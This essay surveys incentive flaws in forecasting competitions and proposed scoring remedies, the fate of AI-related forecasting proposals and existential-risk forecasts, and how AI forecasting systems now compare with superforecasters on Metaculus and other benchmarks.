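A strong favourite has the opposite incentive. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) shows that a forecaster who is much better than the rest can gain by moving their forecasts towards everyone else's, even over many questions. Hedging makes the favourite slightly less accurate but also less likely to lose through bad luck. An organiser therefore can't correct the results just by making every forecast less extreme.

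### When the scoring rule itself is at fault

Sempere and Lawsen also found a scoring flaw that would mislead forecasters even without prizes. Good Judgment Open, a public platform whose best performers can become professional "superforecasters", averaged each person's Brier score over the days a question was open. If the question resolved early, the average covered fewer days, so each day counted for much more.

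For example, a question might have a 10% chance of resolving Yes after two weeks and a 90% chance of resolving No after a year. A forecaster who believes this says p for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards. The forecast p determines the whole score if the question resolves Yes, but counts for only 2 of the 52 weeks if it resolves No. The expected score is therefore 0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p², which is lowest when p is about 74%, so the rule rewards the forecaster for saying 74% instead of 10%.

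The distortion is largest when a question could resolve very soon. For a 1% chance of Yes on the first day of a two-year question, the same calculation gives 88%. (The paper prints 99.86%, apparently because the 1% was entered as 1.) Dividing by the question's full planned length, even when it resolves early, fixes this. Both terms are then multiplied by 2/52, and the best answer is 10% again.

Sempere and Lawsen pointed to a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, on which the crowd's early probabilities looked too high. Their theory could explain this, but so could ordinary overreaction to the news. Good Judgment told them it already knew about the flaw. It had raised it during the original tournament, which a US intelligence research agency sponsored, but other participants voted against a change. Its in-house platform for superforecasters used a proper scoring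 rule.

### Skipped questions and hidden information

An average Brier score also encourages people to avoid hard questions. Someone who knows that an event's true chance is q still expects a score of q(1 − q). A forecaster with an average of 0.16 would therefore expect to worsen it by answering any question with a true chance between 20% and 80%, even if they knew that chance exactly.

Contests also discourage people from sharing information, as Lifland found on Metaculus. Sempere and Lawsen found that nine of the ten highest-ranked Metaculus forecasters had commented on at most 21% of the questions they forecast. Some people might even spread false information. Traders on PredictIt had already seen fake polls, and after one, the price of a contract on a Michigan senator's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 cents.

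BenRoesch, a developer at Cultivate Labs, which built the software for Good Judgment Open and Foretell, replied to the 2020 post. He argued that scoring people relative to the crowd mostly solves the problem of skipped questions, because they gain by working on questions where they can improve on the crowd and should earn nothing by copying it. He accepted that people had a reason to keep discoveries to themselves, but noted that they couldn't hide their probabilities, so others could tell if a comment was misleading. He shared the worry about top-heavy prizes, but said that getting people to forecast at all was "a much, much bigger problem" for his company than the details of how they chose questions.

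Relative scores lead forecasters to neglect some important questions. Sempere's example is a question about whether China's Three Gorges Dam would fail. Lowering the forecast from 3% to nearly 0% could matter a great deal to people living downstream, but it barely changes a Brier score. Some experiments on Foretold addressed this by paying forecasters more for questions the organisers considered important, which is one way to make pay reflect the value of information.

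Forecasters who know nothing about a subject can still gain by copying the average forecast if the platform compares each person's score with the average of everyone's scores. Suppose two forecasters say 40% and 80%, and a third copies their average of 60%. If the event happens, the copier scores 0.16 and the other two average 0.20, where lower is better. If it doesn't happen, the copier scores 0.36 and the other two average 0.40. The copier beats their average by 0.04 either way. Comparing people with the score of the average forecast removes this gain.

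### Shapley values

Rewarding forecasters by their Shapley values, as Sempere proposed in September 2020, would give them more reason to cooperate than to compete. Suppose forecaster A alone would add 4 to the value of a forecast, B alone would add 2, and the two together would add 10. If A joins first, A adds 4 and B adds the remaining 6. If B joins first, B adds 2 and A adds 8. Averaging over the two orders gives A a Shapley value of (4 + 8)/2 = 6 and B a Shapley value of (6 + 2)/2 = 4. These shares add up to 10, and both forecasters gain from working together.

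The calculation quickly becomes very large as more forecasters take part. Ten people can join in about 3.6 million orders, and 30 people can form more than a billion groups. A computer can estimate the result from a random sample of orders. It is harder to find out what each group would have predicted, which the calculation also requires. On a platform where people read each other's comments, removing A's forecast from the average doesn't show what B would have predicted without A's help.

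Sempere used a simpler rule in his project experiment. Half of a forecaster's reward depended on their own improvement on a starting forecast, and half on how much the other forecasters improved on it. Forecasters therefore lose by misreporting their own probabilities and gain by helping the others. But rewards can fall below zero unless the organiser adds a constant, and the total payout depends on how well everyone does. If the organiser instead fixes the total in advance and divides it by score, forecasters compete with each other again and no longer have a reason to cooperate.

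### Lotteries and better yardsticks

Sempere and Lawsen suggested other remedies as well, such as using more questions, treating a missing forecast as if it matched the crowd's, paying a group for its joint accuracy, or separating the people who gather information from those who give probabilities. Organisers could also replace prizes for the top places with a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets.

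In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) designed a lottery in which forecasters always have the best chance of winning if they report their true beliefs. They also proved that no single-prize contest can guarantee this unless it picks the winner partly by chance. Each of the n forecasters starts with a 1/n chance of winning, which rises or falls by 1/n times the difference between their score and the average score of the others. The score is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better.

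In the example with nine forecasters at 60%, a tenth forecaster who honestly says 60% has a 10% chance of the prize. Saying 99% instead gives an 11.6% chance if the event happens and 3.8% if it doesn't, which averages to about 8.5%. Exaggerating won the ordinary contest 60% of the time, but here it lowers the chance of winning.

The lottery hardly favours skill. Nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster among ten has at most a 20% chance of the prize. Witkowski and colleagues therefore added a version that runs a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. The best forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of independent questions grows, but this can take a great many questions. In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) knew of no meaningful competition that had used either this method or a later variant.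 However, BenRoesch had said that Cultivate Labs tried some kind of probabilistic rewards and found them "somewhat helpful".

Srinivasan and colleagues thought the randomness deterred organisers, and proposed a method without it. They compare each forecaster with a weighted combination of the other forecasters' predictions, with weights chosen to fit the outcomes as closely as possible. If an event with a true chance of 5% happens, someone who said 6% scores badly against the outcome but reasonably well against a combined estimate of 4%. On real forecasting data, this method predicted people's later performance better than ordinary scoring did. Its effect on honesty is less certain. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honesty can be the best response to honest rivals when forecasters are compared with the true probability, but a real contest has only an estimate of it.

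### How platforms pay now

Metaculus uses a compromise. Its main tournament measure, the Peer score, takes the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, subtracts the average of that logarithm for everyone else, and multiplies the result by 100. Since March 2024, according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster's share of the prize money has been proportional to the square of their total Peer score, and forecasters with a negative total get nothing. When a question resolves early, the remaining days count as zeros, which avoids the flaw at Good Judgment Open. Many tournaments also hide the crowd's forecast at first so that people can't copy it.

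The platform considered paying in proportion to total scores, but that gave everyone a tiny amount. Under the old formula, the top forecaster would have received an average of 41% of the money in past tournaments. Sylvain, in *New Tournament Scoring*, calculated that squaring the scores would cut this to 21% and raise the top ten's combined share from 61% to 73%.

Metaculus' *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* gives an example with five forecasters, 30 questions and a $1,000 prize pool. One forecaster averages +40 per question, an equally good one joins halfway through, a third averages +10, and the other two have negative scores. The positive totals are 1,200, 600 and 300. Dividing the pool in proportion to their squares gives payments of about $762, $190 and $48, so the forecaster who joined halfway through gets a quarter as much as the equally good one who started on time.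 Since June 2025 Metaculus has not paid prizes below $50, so the $48 would now go to the top two forecasters.

Metaculus calls the rule "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions. In a one-question contest against nine forecasters at 60%, a forecaster who said 99% would win the whole prize 60% of the time. But a forecaster who already had 600 points from other questions would gain about 50 points or lose about 369 from the same gamble. That lowers the expected square of their total from 360,000 to about 275,000, so they do better by forecasting honestly.

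Other recent contests have used different reward rules. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* divided $10,000 according to the forecasts that stood on 17 January. After that date, contestants had no financial reason to hide information or to update their forecasts. The Metaculus Cup, which Metaculus planned to run three times a year with $5,000 in prizes, uses scores averaged over time. *Announcing the Question Links Contest for Metaculus's Spring Cup, $5k Prize Pool* describes a contest that pays people for identifying which questions are relevant to one another, based on how much their links improve a bot's forecasts. The contest resembles the 2021 suggestion to reward information separately from probabilities, although the idea may have arisen independently.

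All of these contests reward accuracy, or contributions to it, and leave question writers to decide which questions are valuable. Metaculus can give some questions more weight than others, but it typically does so to avoid counting closely related questions twice. A forecaster who improves an estimate that a government is waiting for earns no more than one who does equally well on a trivia question.

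## What became of the proposals about AI?

Besides Ought's thread on AI timelines, three of the suggestions in *Announcing the Forecasting Innovation Prize* bear on AI. One concerns the warning signs of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of the mental work people do. Gooen and Sempere called these signs "fire alarms". Another is a stock index, the idea of Tamay Besiroglu, one of the judges, who had compared it to the S&P 500. The third, estimates of the risks in *The Precipice*, would also cover AI, which Ord rated the largest of those risks, at one in ten over the next century.

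Three months earlier, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues had set out a more systematic agenda in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020). They used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's views between rounds. The 15 researchers who took part gave high priority to checking forecasts that have only partly resolved, making forecasts useful for action, and assessing the quality of measures of AI performance. The November proposals about AI dealt with what to forecast and left all three problems open.

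### Warning signs and an index

The fire alarm metaphor comes from a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who argued that no event would make everybody realize at once that it was time to act on AGI. Forecasting such an alarm requires a clearly defined event and some idea beforehand of what people would do if it happened.

In 2023 Open Philanthropy commissioned a long list of AI questions, including a section on general warning signs, from a group that included Sempere. The compilers gave each question one to three stars for importance, and marked many of the most important ones as suitable for a tournament, a research project or data gathering. Where no published source would settle a question, they proposed that a "resolution council" use its judgement to decide the answer. This avoids the need for long, detailed resolution criteria, but forecasters then have to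 predict how the council will rule as well as what will happen.

The star ratings suggest that alarms are hard to choose in advance. The compilers gave one star, the lowest mark, to the question of when an AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reported that OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and that AI agents had found the solution.

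Besiroglu's index is harder to trace. The most similar work is *Future Indices*, a CSET report that combines several overlapping questions on a topic into one summary figure. For example, an index might average the chances of reaching human-level AI by 2035 under three definitions, at 20%, 40% and 60%, which gives 40. If a new model passes a test that matters only to the loosest definition, and that forecast rises to 90%, the index rises to 50 although the other two forecasts have not changed. The S&P 500 weights companies by their market value, but forecasting questions have no natural weights, so whoever chooses them largely decides what the index means.

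Ought's thread has no obvious successor. Sempere later listed Elicit, Ought's forecasting tool, among the projects that end when their main person moves on. Elicit is now the name of an AI assistant for working with research papers.

### Probabilities for the largest risks

The proposal about *The Precipice* came closest to being fully carried out, though probably not because of the prize, since Ord's book had made such estimates an obvious thing to ask for. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics from June to October 2022. The institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, to learn whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds.

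In the institute's 2023 report on the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Both are below Ord's one in ten, although Ord also counted outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses its potential.

Nobody can score those figures yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI then achieved:

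| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

By the superforecasters' figures, the chance of all four outcomes happening would be about 1 in 32,000 if they were independent. But the same advances in language models drove all four. If the outcomes were as closely linked as the figures allow, the chance would be 2.3%. That is still a poor result, but a single large surprise could explain it, and a forecaster who is otherwise well calibrated will sometimes have one. By the domain experts' figures, the chance is between 0.2% and 8.6%.

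The forecasters were, however, too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

The Forecasting Research Institute's next project collects forecasts far more often. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) describes monthly surveys of experts and the public, due to run through 2028. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered questions about AI in science and medicine. The experts included computer scientists, economists, people from industry and staff of policy think tanks. One question was whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. The institute's *What Experts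 and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers a later wave, on AI's effects on AI research.

Repeated surveys could help with the first of Gruetzemacher's priorities, checking forecasts before they resolve. Someone who expects to raise their probability for 2040 next month should already have raised it. If a panel's forecasts keep moving in the same direction, they therefore give evidence of bias long before 2040.

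### Why Sempere expected trouble

In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, an essay that accompanied the long list of questions, Sempere (2023) argued that the questions might not help much. He wrote that people who are good at short-range questions may learn habits that fail over longer periods. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice for next month, but people can keep following it long after it stops being good advice. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance each year, there is an 82% chance that ten years will pass without one. If they do, someone who always says 0% will have a better record than someone who says 2%.

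The tournament's results support him on this. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, yet the superforecasters underestimated how much would change in AI. The institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on the risks by 2100. One way forward, which Sempere had called a "Faustian bargain", is to give more weight to the long-range forecasts of whoever does best on short-range ones. So far the data give no reason to prefer one view of the risks over another on that basis. Three years is a short test, though, and the next group of questions resolves in 2030.

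Sempere also suspected that forecasters were missing the right hypothesis. Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of an explanation that nobody has thought of, and he noted that even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had worked on AI risk for years, failed to predict the rise of large language models. The resolved forecasts fit this suspicion less well. In 2022 the superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups had thought of rapid progress but judged it unlikely, a mistake that evidence can correct.

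His complaint about vague concepts has held up better. Misha Yagudin knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI". Even computing power per dollar becomes unclear when a company such as Inflection raises $1 billion from Nvidia and Microsoft and pays them $1 billion for chips and data centres. One of the tournament's questions for 2030 avoids defining AGI by asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that it exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, but both figures partly reflect what they expected Bostrom to say.

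Other questions resolve too late to be useful, or give forecasters odd incentives. A forecaster gains little by correctly predicting that AI will make everyone unimaginably rich, because the prize would then be worth much less. A high forecast of some danger may also lead people to prevent it, which makes the forecast look wrong. One can instead ask about the risk if nobody acts, but that question never resolves if somebody does.

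Sempere also worried that AI forecasts had little connection to decisions, and the accuracy results can't show whether he was right. The first questions in Metaculus's AI tournament were about the number of papers on language processing, the share of software and information services in US GDP, and the price of graphics chips. He suggested asking whether particular safety research agendas would succeed, or how Open Philanthropy would later judge its own grants, though he conceded that these might be worse forecasting questions.

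### Does everyone underestimate AI?

Forecasts made after 2022 have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

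Even people who follow AI closely have underestimated its progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls a January forecast of how long a software task the best model could complete half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. The best figure was then about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24. By early March, a newer model had reached an estimated 12 hours. The 95% range for that estimate was very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative.

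One prominent exception is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, which predicted faster progress than has occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a preliminary update in July put it at 75%. Few of the people with good general forecasting records overestimated the pace of progress.

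### AI systems that forecast

Neither of the 2020 lists included forecasting by AI, the development that has since changed forecasting most. The 2023 list included a two-star question about when an AI would achieve a Brier score below 0.2 on Open Philanthropy's calibration app.

A modern forecasting system is usually a language model with a research process built around it. The system from the company Cassi, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and discards what is irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces a final probability.

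Metaculus has compared such systems with its best human forecasters since 2024. According to its *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professionals have three days for each question and can read each other's comments, while the bots answer in the last hour and a half without seeing the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten bots with the highest total scores on a separate set of questions, so that luck on the shared questions can't get a bot onto the team. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what happened. If the bots gave that outcome 50% and the professionals gave it 61%, the bots score about −20.

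That was roughly the bots' average in the second quarter of 2025. It had improved to −1.25 by spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26, which is like saying 50% when the professionals say 50.13%. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a standard error of about 3 points, so either side could still have a true lead of about 6 points. In the individual rankings, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, compared with nine of the top ten in the spring.

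Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. The Cup has about fifty questions and involves a lot of luck, according to Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and a system from the company Preseen came third. An AI won for the first time that summer, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), and AI systems took the top two places, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). The Cup averages scores over time, which may favour bots because they can update at any hour. The comparison with the professionals, by contrast, counts only the forecasts standing at the close.

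These were mostly specialised systems. A simpler Metaculus bot running Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring Cup. But according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, it also ranked 33rd among the 54 participants who had forecast more than three quarters of the questions.

A third comparison is more contested. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. However, the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI anchored to market prices will follow the market even when it overreacts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a stake in the answer, and it concedes that its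 own comparisons for clients are a small sample. By contrast, de Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents were now close to human performance, after denying it a year earlier, but had been working with Preseen.

### What cheap forecasts change

Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI system can answer a narrow or confidential question right away, without waiting for volunteers to take an interest. This makes the forecasting hotline and the on-demand forecasts that Sempere proposed in September 2020 much easier to provide. AI also eases Lifland's problem of forecasters who skim, since a bot can research every question at length.

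Another September project was to measure how accuracy depends on the effort spent on a forecast. This would be slow and expensive with people, but Metaculus has done a version of it with bots. It ran eight models both normally and with more reasoning, and each scored better with more reasoning. GPT-5.1's average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3.

There is less evidence that machines have solved the shortage of good questions. ForecastBench generates some of its questions automatically by putting economic figures, share prices and similar data into templates, and takes the rest from existing platforms. In the CruxBench experiment, models that wrote their own smaller questions barely beat random timing. Even tournament organisers find questions difficult. Metaculus had to annul 30 of the 327 in its spring contest.

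AI may eventually help more with questions about what would happen under different policies. Prediction markets handle these questions badly because they have to refund everyone if the condition never comes true. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at such questions than at ordinary ones. Its researchers are now testing AI systems on *Freeciv*, a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the outcomes, which they can't do with a real government.

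AI forecasters, like human ones, still struggle to predict developments in AI. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. A solution to one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, appeared in September.
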